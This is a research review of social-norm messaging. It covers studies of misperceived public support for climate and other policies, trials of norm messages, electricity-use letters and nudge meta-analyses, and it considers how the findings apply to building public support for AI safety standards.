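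The study is more useful as a test of the information view. Half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each harm, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that a little more explanation doesn't make people much more worried, although 74% of participants said they already had at least moderate knowledge of AI and may have learned little. Political outlook didn't predict overall concern. People who assume that conservatives are unconcerned about AI could therefore be wrong, but the sample was small and came from an online recruitment platform.

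In an AI Policy Institute poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. A voter could expect this and still think most people would oppose regulation.

The closest evidence comes from the petitions in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. Even people who chose the optimistic petition were right to expect it to get the fewest signatures, which is slight evidence against the idea that people wrongly think the public is enthusiastic about AI. However, ranking three petitions is much easier than estimating how many people support a law, and someone could rank them correctly while misjudging the level of support by 30 percentage points.

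### The gap in climate policy

In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) compared perceived and actual public support for climate policies, a comparison that is missing for AI. In April and May 2021, they asked 6,119 US adults to estimate what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies. They checked the guesses against national polls from the same year by Yale's climate communication programme. Those polls used the same survey company and policy descriptions, so any wording that made a policy sound attractive should have raised the guesses too.

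| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43.3% | 22.7 |
| Support a carbon tax, with equal cuts in other taxes | 67% | 36.6% | 30.4 |
| Support solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43.4% | 36.6 |
| Support 100% renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | about 43.5% | about 22.5 |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 37.9% | 28.1 |

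(For renewable electricity, the paper prints an average guess of 39.5%, but the confidence interval it gives for the gap implies about 43.5%.)

On each question, between 79% and 88% of participants guessed too low. People in every state underestimated support for the policies by at least 20 points on average. People with doctorates were off by 27 points, barely better than the 28 points for people who hadn't finished high school. Participants were no better at judging their own state than the whole country.

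Conservatives made larger errors than liberals, which fits the false consensus effect, but even people who called themselves very liberal were off by 22 percentage points. Sparkman and colleagues also found somewhat larger errors among people who watched conservative news or lived in states with few climate protests. These are correlations, so they don't show that the news or the lack of protests caused the errors.

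The guesses hardly depended on the policy. Actual support for solar and wind power on public land was 14 points higher than support for renewable electricity by 2035, but the average guesses for the two were almost identical. People seem to have used one rough idea of how much Americans care about the climate to answer every question. If they do the same with AI, they might guess a similar figure for safety standards, which are very popular, and for a pause, which may not be. They would then greatly underestimate support for standards, but only slightly underestimate or even overestimate support for a pause.

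We shouldn't assume the 30-point gap also holds for AI. Participants' guesses about national support for the climate policies roughly matched actual support among Republicans, which was lower than among other Americans. Most Republicans support safety standards for AI, so someone who judges national opinion by picturing Republicans would still correctly expect a majority to support them. But Trump's opposition to new AI rules might lead people to think most of his voters oppose them too.

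*Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (Law and Syropoulos, 2025) found that Americans similarly underestimate how much their society cares about future generations, a subject closer to long-term AI risk. Congressional staff have also underestimated public support for limits on carbon pollution.

### Guessing towards 50%

Many people who don't know a percentage guess something near 50% because it seems safest. When actual support is high, these guesses lower the average estimate, so a gap between actual and estimated support doesn't necessarily mean that people have a false picture of society.

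Suppose 80% of adults support safety tests and a pollster asks ten people to estimate the figure. Six know that it is 80%, and four have no idea and say 50%. The average guess is

(6 × 80 + 4 × 50) / 10 = 68

The pollster could report that the public underestimates support by 12 points, yet none of the ten believes that supporters are in the minority. The same thing happens if everyone knows a little and hedges. If *k* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much people know, then

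guess = 50 + *k* × (actual − 50)

With *k* at 0.5, people would guess 65% when actual support is 80%, and 68% when it is 86%, the level Quinnipiac found for safety standards. But they would overestimate support for unpopular measures, guessing 35% when actual support is 20%.

Hedging towards 50% can't fully explain the climate results. If every participant had answered 50%, they would have underestimated support for the carbon tax by 17 points, but the actual gap was 30. Hedging also can't bring the average below 50% when true support is above it. If people were hedging this way, they believed support was even lower than they said. With *k* at 0.5, someone who thinks 37% of Americans support a policy would say 43.5%. So at least part of the climate gap looks like a real misperception.

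Guesses below 50% have other possible explanations. Sparkman and colleagues found that answers bunched around 25% as well as 50%, so some people may have picked a round number without much thought. Participants may also have counted only firm supporters. In Quinnipiac's AI poll, the 73% who were concerned about human survival included 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Someone who took "concerned" to mean "very concerned" could correctly answer 38%, but a researcher who compared that answer with the total would record an error of 35 points. And if people exaggerate their own support to pollsters, the guesses may be closer to the truth than the polls are.

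Comparing popular and unpopular opinions doesn't always show whether people underestimate support for a cause or just guess towards 50%. PsyPost's *Americans vastly underestimate public support for diversity and inclusion* describes a study in which people underestimated agreement with statements in favour of diversity and overestimated agreement with statements against it. The researchers took this as evidence that people underestimate support for diversity. But if the statements in favour were popular and those against were not, people who guessed towards 50% would have made the same errors.

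A good test for AI needs some opinions on which the two explanations predict opposite errors. A restrictive measure that few people support would work, as would a favourable view of AI that most people share. The results of the 2026 polls suggest some candidates:

| Opinion | Actual share | Error if people guess towards 50% | Error if people think the public is less worried about AI than it is |
|---|---|---|---|
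| AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards | 86% | Too low | Too low |
| States should not be allowed to regulate AI | 16% | Too high | Too high |
| A ban on more powerful AI is better than mandatory standards | 21% | Too high | Too low |
| AI will be good for medical research | 57% | Slightly too low | Too high |

The question about the ban is the most informative of these. If people guess that 35% prefer a ban to mandatory standards, they are probably guessing towards 50%. If they guess 10%, they underestimate how worried others are. The question about medical research would be less useful, since 57% is close to 50%.

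The difference matters to a campaigner, though perhaps less than it seems. A voter who is convinced that most of her neighbours oppose safety tests has a false belief that a good poll could correct. If she says 50% because she has no idea, she doesn't feel outnumbered, but she may still keep quiet because she thinks half the people she talks to will disagree with her. She would learn something from the poll too. Pollsters could tell these voters apart by asking how sure they are of their estimates. Experiments that corrected people's estimates on other subjects give some idea of whether either voter would act differently after seeing the poll.

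### Could a language model estimate the gap?

Surveys cost money, so researchers have tried to predict people's beliefs about others without asking them. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used survey data from almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Respondents had said whether they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would. On average, they underestimated the share of others willing to give by about 29 percentage points.

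The researchers gave four language models facts about each country, such as its average age, income and temperature, along with the share of people who were actually willing to pay, and asked each model to predict the average guess. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, with an average error of about 5 points, and the gaps it predicted correlated at 0.77 with the real ones. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong by 13 to 15 points. An ordinary statistical regression on the same data did about as well as Claude, so a language model offers no clear gain in accuracy where researchers already have some surveys.

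The advantage of a language model is that it can make a prediction without any examples. When Claude was given only a country's name, its average error was about 7.6 points. The researchers also tested models on 24 questions about American climate policies. The average error was 3.7 points for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 8.3 for Claude. Gemini didn't answer any of these questions, perhaps because of a filter on political subjects.

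It is less clear whether the models were reasoning about public opinion. Three of the four were trained after the original survey came out, so they could have memorised its results. Powdthavee and Geiger think this is unlikely, partly because each country's gap appeared only in a chart and on an interactive website. Predictions also got worse when they left out how many people were willing to pay. But when they replaced those figures with false ones, Claude's error rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. If Claude had relied heavily on the figures, its error should have risen much more.

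Nobody has tested the method on AI policy, and its predictions can't be checked without a survey of people's guesses. A model's training data probably includes many articles reporting that people underestimate support for climate action, so the model might predict that people underestimate support for AI audits by 25 points even if they don't underestimate it at all. The training data would also be out of date on an issue whose salience has tripled in ten months. Even so, an error of 5 or 8 points is tolerable when the only aim is to choose what to survey first. A campaigner could use a model to predict which groups, such as Republicans or people under 30, are most likely to underestimate support for safety standards, and then pay for a survey of those groups.

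## What norm messages do to support for policies

If a survey found that Americans underestimate support for AI safety standards, campaigners would still need to know whether telling people the true figure makes them more likely to support the standards. No published randomised trial appears to have tested this for AI regulation, safety testing or a pause. The closest evidence comes from climate policy.

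Researchers have run experiments on AI policy and experiments on norms about AI, but seem not to have combined the two. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey by researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Gothenburg on rules for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary policies whose features vary at random, which shows which features make a rule popular. The experiment would also test a norm message if one feature were how many other people supported the rule.

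*Would I regret being different?* (2025) describes an experiment that did vary a norm. Participants imagined being new at a consulting firm, where they could either ask a senior analyst for help or use an AI tool. They first saw which option their boss or colleagues preferred. But the researchers measured how much participants regretted their choice after clients disliked the work, which is a weak indication of whether they would support a law. Battiston and colleagues found that political speeches changed support for government intervention, but the speeches weren't norm messages.

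Climate researchers are further ahead partly because they have measured both actual and perceived public opinion for over a decade. Sparkman and colleagues also found a gap between the two in the United States that was large enough to be worth correcting.

### Two steps, either of which can fail

To increase support for a policy, a norm message has to raise a person's estimate of how many others support it, and the higher estimate has to make her more favourable to the policy. The first step can happen without the second, because someone may learn that most people disagree with her and conclude that they are wrong.

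For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed the same Americans several times before and after the Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage in June 2015. After the ruling, people thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes stayed the same. In a separate experiment, however, telling people that a favourable ruling was likely increased both their own support and the support they perceived among others.

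The ruling changed the perceived norm even though it wasn't a poll. People apparently treat an institution's decision as a clue to what the public thinks. A new AI law might therefore shift the perceived norm as a norm campaign would, though perhaps only slightly. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) cites for comparison an earlier study in which Americans who learned that their state had passed a renewable energy mandate raised their estimates of public support for it by only 2.5 percentage points.

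### A message that left policy support unchanged

Geiger and colleagues tested a public consensus message on 3,653 adults in 11 countries, including Brazil, China, Germany and India, in September and October 2022. Participants first guessed what percentage of people in their country believed that humans were partly or mainly responsible for climate change. In every country, the guesses were lower than the figure from a 2020 YouGov survey, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil.

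The share of people who guessed too low ranged from 48% in Indonesia to 70% in Germany. The rest guessed about right or too high, so an accurate figure would have lowered some people's estimates.

The researchers then randomly divided the participants into two groups and reminded everyone of their own guess. One group also saw a chart and a message that began "You might be interested to know that a recent survey showed" and gave the true figure for their country, which ranged from 71% to 88%. The analysis covered only people who already believed that humans contribute to climate change, because there were too few sceptics to study separately.

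The message had no detectable effect on how high a priority these people thought the government should give to climate change, how willing they were to change the way they lived, or how confident they were that people in their country could prevent the harm together. The one possible exception was their willingness to give strangers their opinion on climate change, which rose by 0.05 standard deviations, though the range of plausible values includes zero. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had read the message would be more willing than a randomly chosen person who had not about 51% of the time.

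One explanation is that people ignored the message. Geiger and colleagues tested this in a small follow-up with 219 people in Brazil, where the gap was largest. The message raised their estimates of the consensus by 10.8 points, so people in Brazil don't seem to have ignored it, though the researchers didn't check the other ten countries.

A second explanation is that the message was about what people believed caused climate change, while the question was about what the government should do. Someone can learn that 88% of Brazilians accept that humans are warming the planet and still think that few of them want the government to make it a priority. The results fit this explanation. Among people who read the message, estimates of how many others wanted the government to give the issue high priority were only 1.4 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

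Earlier experiments had found larger effects, but many used invented figures, which Geiger and colleagues suspect exaggerated how united public opinion was. This may be less of a problem for AI campaigners, because true support for safety standards, at 86–89%, is about as high as any figure a researcher would plausibly invent.

### Three messages in 42 countries

Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of norm message in *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*. They analysed data on 16,089 people in 42 countries from a larger experiment on climate change. Each person had seen one of the messages or, as a control, an excerpt from *Great Expectations*.

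- The pluralistic-ignorance message asked people to guess how many others in their country considered climate change a global emergency, then gave the survey result.
- The dynamic-norm message described growing public concern about climate change, growing support for climate policies and growing approval of sustainable behaviour, with a chart of the trend in 11 countries.
- The work-together message was a flyer that said most people were trying to reduce their carbon footprint and urged readers to join them.

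Participants then rated their belief that climate change was a serious threat and their support for nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes, on scales from 0 to 100. They also said whether they would share a climate tip on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a dull number-sorting task, and the researchers would pay for a tree for each page. The table shows how each message changed the average compared with the control group. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

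| Message | Belief (0–100) | Policy support (0–100) | Willing to share (percentage points) | Trees (0–8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic norm | +1.10 | +1.27* | +7* | −0.08 |
| Work together | −0.09 | +0.23 | +5* | −0.37* |
| Pluralistic ignorance | +0.90 | +0.64 | +2 | −0.12 |

Only the dynamic-norm message clearly increased support for policies, and by little more than one point out of 100. The pluralistic-ignorance message, which corrects a false belief as the first view recommends, had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Each group had about 4,000 people, so these estimates are fairly precise, and that message's true average effect was probably no more than about 1.6 points.

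The dynamic-norm message may have worked because it described a trend, or because it was the only message that said people supported climate policies. An AI campaign could do both by saying that support for regulation is growing, as Navigator Research has found.

#### Do strict cultures respond more?

Acierno and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether norm messages work better in tight cultures, where norms are strict. If people there pay more attention to norms, a message about norms should influence them more. They found little sign of this. For policy support, neither the dynamic-norm message nor the work-together message had a significantly different effect in tight cultures than in loose ones.

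The effect of the pluralistic-ignorance message did differ between loose and tight cultures, but in the opposite direction from the one Acierno and colleagues expected. The message raised policy support by 1.85 points in loose cultures, such as the Netherlands, and had no clear effect in tight ones, such as Singapore. This resembles what the model of Gavrilets and colleagues implies, that publishing polls will help most in loose cultures, but it isn't strong support for the model. The difference was no longer significant once Acierno and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, and a second analysis found that the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

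Nationality may also matter because researchers had developed and tested all three messages mainly in the United States and other rich countries. Among Acierno and colleagues' American participants, each message changed at least one of the outcomes. A campaign in the United States might therefore do somewhat better than the averages suggest, and one elsewhere probably shouldn't just translate an American message.

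### What people in another country think

A voter who would otherwise support limits on AI at home might oppose them if she expects Chinese companies to continue without them. Climate policy raises the same worry, and *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) tested whether information about Chinese opinion would ease it.

They first surveyed people in both countries. Americans and Chinese people each underestimated how many people in their own country and in the other believed that global warming was happening. People also based their guesses about others partly on their own views. In the United States, 64% of people expected their country to keep its side of a voluntary 2014 climate agreement with China. They guessed that 59% of Americans shared this expectation, while people who didn't share it guessed 40%.

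In March 2015, Mildenberger and Tingley surveyed 2,073 Americans and told a random subset that 98% of the Chinese population believed global warming was happening. Support for the agreement rose by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was statistically significant but smaller among conservatives.

Mildenberger and Tingley tested whether support rose because people became more confident that China would comply. They had asked participants how many Chinese citizens expected China to meet its goals, and estimated that changes in these answers explained 0.09 of the 0.35-point increase in support. That is about a quarter, although they report "nearly 40%". By either figure, most of the increase must have had another cause. The estimate also assumes that nothing else influenced both participants' expectations and their support, which is hard to guarantee.

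The 98% figure may have been too high, because it came from an online survey that didn't allow people to answer "don't know". In the 2020 YouGov survey, which did allow that answer, 92% of Chinese respondents said the climate was changing. A campaigner who wanted to copy this approach for an international agreement on AI would first need a reliable poll of Chinese opinion on AI, and would also have to explain why Chinese public opinion should affect what the Chinese government does.

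### Messages about the policy itself

If messages about climate beliefs fail because they are too far from policy, a message that reports support for the policy itself should do better. Law, Gittle and colleagues tested such a message in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (2025). They used proposals to protect future generations, including congressional reviews of the long-term effects of laws and a retirement age of 75 for officials. None of the proposals was about AI, though the researchers mention AI as one of the threats to future generations.

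In a national survey, at least 70% of Americans supported each of 20 such proposals. A second sample underestimated this support by 28 to 46 percentage points. Law and colleagues then recruited 796 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They asked participants to guess how many Americans supported each of the ten most underestimated proposals. A randomly chosen half then saw bar charts of the true figures. Finally, everyone guessed again and gave their own opinion.

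People who saw the charts estimated public support to be 26 points higher than people who didn't. Their own support was 0.32 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6. This effect is much larger than in the climate trials, as the next table shows. Its last column divides each change by the length of the scale, which makes the studies roughly comparable.

| Study | What the message reported | Change in policy support | Share of the scale |
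|---|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues | Support for the same proposals | +0.32 (scale from 1 to 6) | 6.4% |
| Mildenberger and Tingley | Chinese belief in global warming | +0.35 (0 to 10) | 3.5% |
| Acierno and colleagues | Growing concern and policy support | +1.27 (0 to 100) | 1.3% |
| Acierno and colleagues | Belief that climate change is an emergency | +0.64 (0 to 100), could be chance | 0.6% |
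| Geiger and colleagues | Belief that humans contribute to climate change | None detected | About 0 |

The study by Law and colleagues is the most encouraging for AI campaigners, because a message about AI could also name the exact policy. But such messages may have less effect in practice. Law and colleagues picked the proposals with the largest gaps and described them without mentioning any costs. Participants' first guesses averaged 52%, so many may have had no idea and guessed near the middle. Such people are easier to correct than people who are sure that the public disagrees with them.

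Results from Prolific also don't always replicate in other samples. In the same project, Law and colleagues tested a moral argument that asked people to imagine leaving broken glass on a path where a child might step on it years later. Among 975 Prolific users, the argument increased support for policies to protect future generations. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a nationally representative sample, the effect on policy support was less than a third as large and could have been due to chance. They haven't repeated the bar chart test with a nationally representative sample.

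Another favourable result comes from *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, by the economist Peter Andre and colleagues. They had American adults divide money between themselves and a climate charity. Some participants first learned how many Americans try to fight global warming, or how many think people should. This information increased donations and support for climate policies, most of all among people who doubted that climate change was a serious threat.

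### What a small effect amounts to

Suppose a message raises people's estimates of public support for AI safety tests by 10 points, about as much as in Brazil, and each of those points raises their own support by 0.1 points. Then support rises by

10 × 0.1 = 1 percentage point

The 0.1 is an assumption. Law and colleagues' results imply a value closer to 0.25 if we treat their six-point scale as running from 0 to 100, and Geiger and colleagues' results imply roughly zero.

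A one-point rise in support may still be worthwhile. If the message reached every American adult, it would add more than two million supporters. If it reached a fifth of them, national support would rise by only 0.2 points. The value of a one-point rise also depends on the current level of support. A rise from 49.5% to 50.5% could decide a ballot measure, while a rise from 86% to 87% probably wouldn't change any legislator's vote.

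Such effects are also hard to detect. The number of people that an experiment needs in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is support without the message and *p*₂ is support with it. The number 7.85 comes from two conventions. The experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none.

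| Support without the message | Support with the message | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 37,500 |
| 60% | 63% | 4,100 |
| 60% | 65% | 1,500 |
| 86% | 87% | 18,300 |

An experiment on AI with 1,000 people in each group would therefore probably miss an effect of one or even three points, so a null result wouldn't show that norm messages don't work. When a small study does find a statistically significant effect, the estimate is likely to be too high, because a small effect passes the test only when chance makes it look larger.

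Researchers can use fewer participants if they measure support on a scale instead of with a yes-or-no question, since a scale also captures shifts from weak to strong support. They can also ask the same people before and after the message, though this makes it easier for participants to guess what the study is about.

### Saying what the researcher wants to hear

A demand effect occurs when participants work out what a study is for and give the answer they think the researcher wants. Studies of norm messages are especially prone to this. When a participant guesses that 50% of people support a proposal, sees a bar chart showing that 80% do, and is then asked whether she supports it, she can easily tell which answer the researcher wants. All the trials above that measured policy support did so shortly after the message, so they also don't show whether the change lasts.

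Demand effects could explain why people's words and actions sometimes differ. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes surveys in Germany and the United States by Kevin Tiede and colleagues. Participants who read that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their household income to the environmental charity WWF became more willing to do so themselves. But the message had no obvious effect on how many donated when they had the chance.

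Their stated willingness may still have been sincere. In the first of Tiede's surveys, only 4% of people donated. Detecting a rise to 5% would take about 6,700 people in each group, and all five surveys together had just over 5,000 participants, so the message could have increased the share of donors by a quarter without the researchers noticing. Participants in Andre's study gave more readily, but they were dividing money that the researchers had provided, while Tiede's participants would have had to give up part of their own income.

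A trial about AI could reduce demand effects in several ways. The researchers could show the control group an equally striking poll on another subject, so that both groups feel they have been told something. They could ask about AI policy among a dozen other issues, or in a separate survey that seems to come from someone else. They could also count how many people sign a real petition or write to a representative, since people are less likely to make that effort just to please a researcher.

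### Where support is already high

A ceiling effect occurs when so many people already support something that a message has little room to increase support. 86% of Americans already favour independent safety standards for AI companies, so a message that persuaded a tenth of everyone else would raise support only to 87.4%.

The message "86% of Americans want safety standards" is impressive because support is so high, but that also leaves few people to persuade. Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems has far more room to grow, but campaigners can't truthfully say that most people prefer a ban to mandatory standards.

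Ceiling effects may partly explain the results of Geiger and colleagues, who analysed only people who already believed that humans contribute to climate change. They may also explain why Andre and colleagues found the largest effects among climate sceptics, whose responses had the most room to increase. Law and colleagues avoided this problem in the test of their moral argument by choosing proposals that people neither strongly supported nor strongly opposed.

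For AI safety standards, it is probably best to measure something other than support. An experiment could ask whether people would accept a year's delay to new AI products in exchange for the standards, or whether a candidate's position on AI would affect their vote. These answers probably have more room to change than support does, because AI is still a low priority for most people.

### What may not carry over from climate to AI

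Acierno and colleagues warn that climate change may be an unusual case, because it is politically divisive and because countries differ greatly in how much they have caused it and how much it harms them. Americans are less divided by party over AI safety standards than over climate policy, which is a reason to expect norm messages to work better for AI.

Opinions about AI are probably also less settled than opinions about carbon taxes, which some people have argued about for twenty years. Someone who has never thought about safety audits might take the majority's view in a poll as a sensible starting point, but an opponent's poll could change their mind back just as easily.

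A more basic uncertainty is how far people underestimate public support. If they guess that 70% of Americans support AI safety standards, a message reporting 86% can raise their estimates by at most 16 points. If each of those points adds 0.1 points to their own support, the message would add at most 1.6 points. If they already guess 80%, it would add at most 0.6. Researchers can't estimate a campaign's likely benefit until they ask people for their guesses.

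Norm messages about AI will also go out of date faster than those about climate change. Geiger and colleagues could use YouGov's figures from August 2020 in an experiment in September 2022 because public opinion on the causes of climate change moves slowly. The salience of AI tripled in ten months. By the time researchers had designed a trial, recruited 8,000 people and published the results, the figure in their message might no longer be true.

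## What norm messages do to behaviour, and how long it lasts

Researchers have followed people's behaviour for months or years after a norm message in studies of household electricity use, women's employment and conflict in schools, but apparently not in any study of AI. How long the effect lasts matters because a voter who tells a pollster that she supports safety tests may have forgotten the message that persuaded her by the time she can vote on them, and a chatbot user who agrees that people should check its answers has to keep checking them.

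### Letters about electricity

The San Marcos experiment, in which researchers told households how their electricity use compared with their neighbours', inspired a much larger programme. The company Opower mails households "home energy reports", which compare their energy use with that of 100 neighbours in similar houses and give tips on saving energy. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports in *Opower* that twelve utilities randomly assigned nearly 600,000 households either to receive the reports or to a control group. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott 2011) estimated that the average programme reduced energy use by 2.0%, about as much as raising the price of electricity by 11–20% would in the short run.

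*The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) followed 234,000 households in Opower's three longest-running programmes for four to five years to find out what happens when the reports stop. After about two years, the utilities stopped sending reports to some randomly chosen recipients and kept sending them to the rest.

Daily meter readings from one utility showed that households cut their electricity use within days of the first report, by the equivalent of turning off six 60-watt bulbs for an hour, and then began to slip back. Households that received a report every three months lost about half of their initial savings within two months. At that rate, the immediate effect of an early report would have disappeared in just over three months, but the next report always arrived before then. After the first four reports, this cycle weakened. Each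 new report had less than a fifth of the immediate effect of the earlier ones, but households were by then saving more in total.

The next table shows the average saving in kilowatt-hours (kWh) per day, compared with households that never received a report. A typical household used about 30 kWh per day.

| Site | Second year, everyone receiving reports | Later years, reports stopped | Later years, reports continued | Loss per year after reports stopped |
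|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Midwest | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Northwest | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Southwest | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.09 |

Households whose letters had stopped still saved about 2% of their electricity on average over the next two to three years. Allcott and Rogers estimate that these savings shrank by 10–20% a year and would take five to ten years to disappear if they kept shrinking by the same amount each year, though their estimates for the three sites imply closer to five to seven years. Households that kept getting letters saved 50–60% more than those whose letters stopped, so people were still responding to them even after two years.

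These trials are some of the best evidence on how long a norm campaign can work. They were very large, they measured electricity use from meters, and only about 2% of households asked to stop receiving the reports. But the reports also contained personal feedback and tips, so we can't tell from the trials how much of the saving came from the comparison with neighbours.

The lasting effect followed two years of letters, whereas someone who sees a single poll about AI has received the equivalent of one. In an earlier working paper on a pilot in Minnesota, Allcott found that the savings from quarterly letters shrank between letters and recovered when the next one arrived. Allcott and Rogers calculate that a utility could get more than three times the savings per dollar that a single letter provides if it repeated the letters at first and then sent them less often.

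### One correction in Riyadh

A single message can sometimes have effects months later. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. In October 2017 they brought 500 men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in his group.

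In an anonymous survey of men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room had agreed, even though the closest guess won a prize. The researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their own group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs.

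Of the men who had seen the figure, 32% chose the job service, compared with 23% of those who had not. As the first view predicts, the increase came entirely from men who had guessed too low, among whom sign-ups rose from 21% to about 33%.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. In the control group, 6% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home since the experiment, and 1% said their wives had been interviewed for one. Among men who had seen the true level of support, the figures were 16% and 6%. These men also still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support. Slightly more of their wives had jobs outside the home, but the study was too small to tell whether that was due to chance.

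The husbands reported these results themselves, which is the weakest part of the evidence. A man who has learned that his neighbours approve of working women may be more willing to say that his wife has applied for a job, even if she would have applied anyway. The researchers also lost 24% of the men before the follow-up or couldn't match their answers, though these men resembled the rest.

A second experiment avoids the problem of self-reports. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Of the women who were told this, 33% chose the mall, compared with 18% of the others. Company records show that 26% of the women who were told, and 15% of the others,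 turned up for work there.

These effects are far larger than those of the climate messages. Bursztyn and colleagues studied a setting where support was very high, and people who had badly underestimated it could act on the correction within minutes by accepting a job or entering a wife's phone number. Support for AI safety standards is about as high, but nobody has shown that Americans underestimate it, and voters who learn of it usually have no immediate chance to vote on such standards.

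The researchers also didn't ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the figure, so a few opponents may have changed their minds. But the effect was just as large among men who had supported women working from the start. They apparently became more willing to act on a view they already held.

### Pupils who set an example

In both of these studies, an outsider told people what their group did or thought. In *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow tried to change what pupils saw one another do. They randomised a programme against bullying and other conflict across 56 schools with 24,191 pupils. In each school that received it, a small group of pupils took a public stand against the kinds of conflict common there.

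*The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia* describes how an adaptation of such a programme works. Pupils name up to ten others in their year they have spent the most time with. A research assistant then meets every week with some of the best-connected pupils, who choose which problems to tackle. In the schools that ran the original programme, these pupils turned their slogans into posters and displayed their own photographs.

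Paluck and colleagues first reported that officially recorded conflict had fallen by 30%. They calculated this by dividing a fall of 0.06 by a control-group average of 0.20, but they had rounded both numbers and adjusted only one for differences between schools and pupils. In a *Correction* (2018), they reduced the figure to 25% and noted that the overall effect was still not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The programme may well have reduced conflict, but either percentage alone makes the result look much more certain than it is.

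The effect was stronger in schools where the group included more "social referents", the pupils others paid most attention to. These pupils also spread the idea that conflict was less normal. If this carries over to AI, a respected colleague who openly checks a chatbot's work could influence an office more than a national statistic.

### Why some effects last

A norm message is more likely to have a lasting effect if it leads people to change something that stays changed, such as their home's insulation. The energy reports led slightly more households to join their utility's schemes for insulation and efficient appliances. At the southwestern site, 48 in every 1,000 households that received reports took part in such a scheme, compared with 44 in every 1,000 that didn't. The extra participation explained only a small share of the savings. Allcott and Rogers conclude that the rest came from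 new habits and from smaller purchases they couldn't observe, such as efficient light bulbs, which keep saving electricity after the household has thrown the report away.

The Saudi job service could have had a similar effect. A man had to sign up only once, and the service then sent a reminder every week in the form of an email with links to vacancies. A campaign on AI could do the same by asking people who have just seen a poll to sign up for emails about when a bill comes up for a vote. A company that wants staff to check AI output could set its software to reject any AI-written report that doesn't list its sources. The software would then remind staff every time, even if they had forgotten the message.

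It also helps if people can see each other following the norm. When one woman starts a job outside her home, her neighbours can see it and may revise their view of what is acceptable. Neighbours can't see how much electricity a household uses, which may be one reason households saved more when the letters continued. Checking a chatbot's answer is also hard to see. A manager sees the finished memo but not whether its author looked up the citations, so an office can look careless even if everyone in it checks.

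Continued contact with the group may also help a correction last. The men in Riyadh lived near the men whose opinions they had just learned. In another Saudi survey, men who often discussed whether women should work misjudged other men's views only very slightly, while men who rarely discussed it made large errors. If a correction starts conversations, those conversations could therefore help sustain it. The Princeton students also lived alongside the peers whose real attitudes they had learned about, and they were drinking less four to six months later. A voter who is told what "US adults" think doesn't have this kind of contact with the group.

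Repetition is the best supported of these explanations, because the utilities chose at random which households stopped getting letters. The other explanations rest on comparisons between studies that differ in many ways, and no experiment has varied visibility or contact while keeping the message the same.

### How large is the average effect?

Impressive norm experiments are easy to cherry-pick, so researchers also pool results in meta-analyses. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 publications on nudges, including default options, reminders and information about what other people do. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, about 62% of the time, a randomly chosen person who received the nudge would do more of the desired behaviour than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

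Later that year, Maier and colleagues argued that this average was mostly a product of publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and researchers often don't submit studies that find none. Mertens and colleagues had found signs of this bias themselves. Maier and colleagues used the pattern of published results to estimate how many weak results were missing. Their corrected average was 0.04 standard deviations, with zero at the edge of the plausible range. That would reduce the 62% to 51%.

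The correction is an estimate, since nobody can count studies that were never published. The effects also varied a great deal, so some nudges could work even though the average is almost zero. An average that combines automatic pension enrolment with a poster about neighbours' recycling may not tell us much about either.

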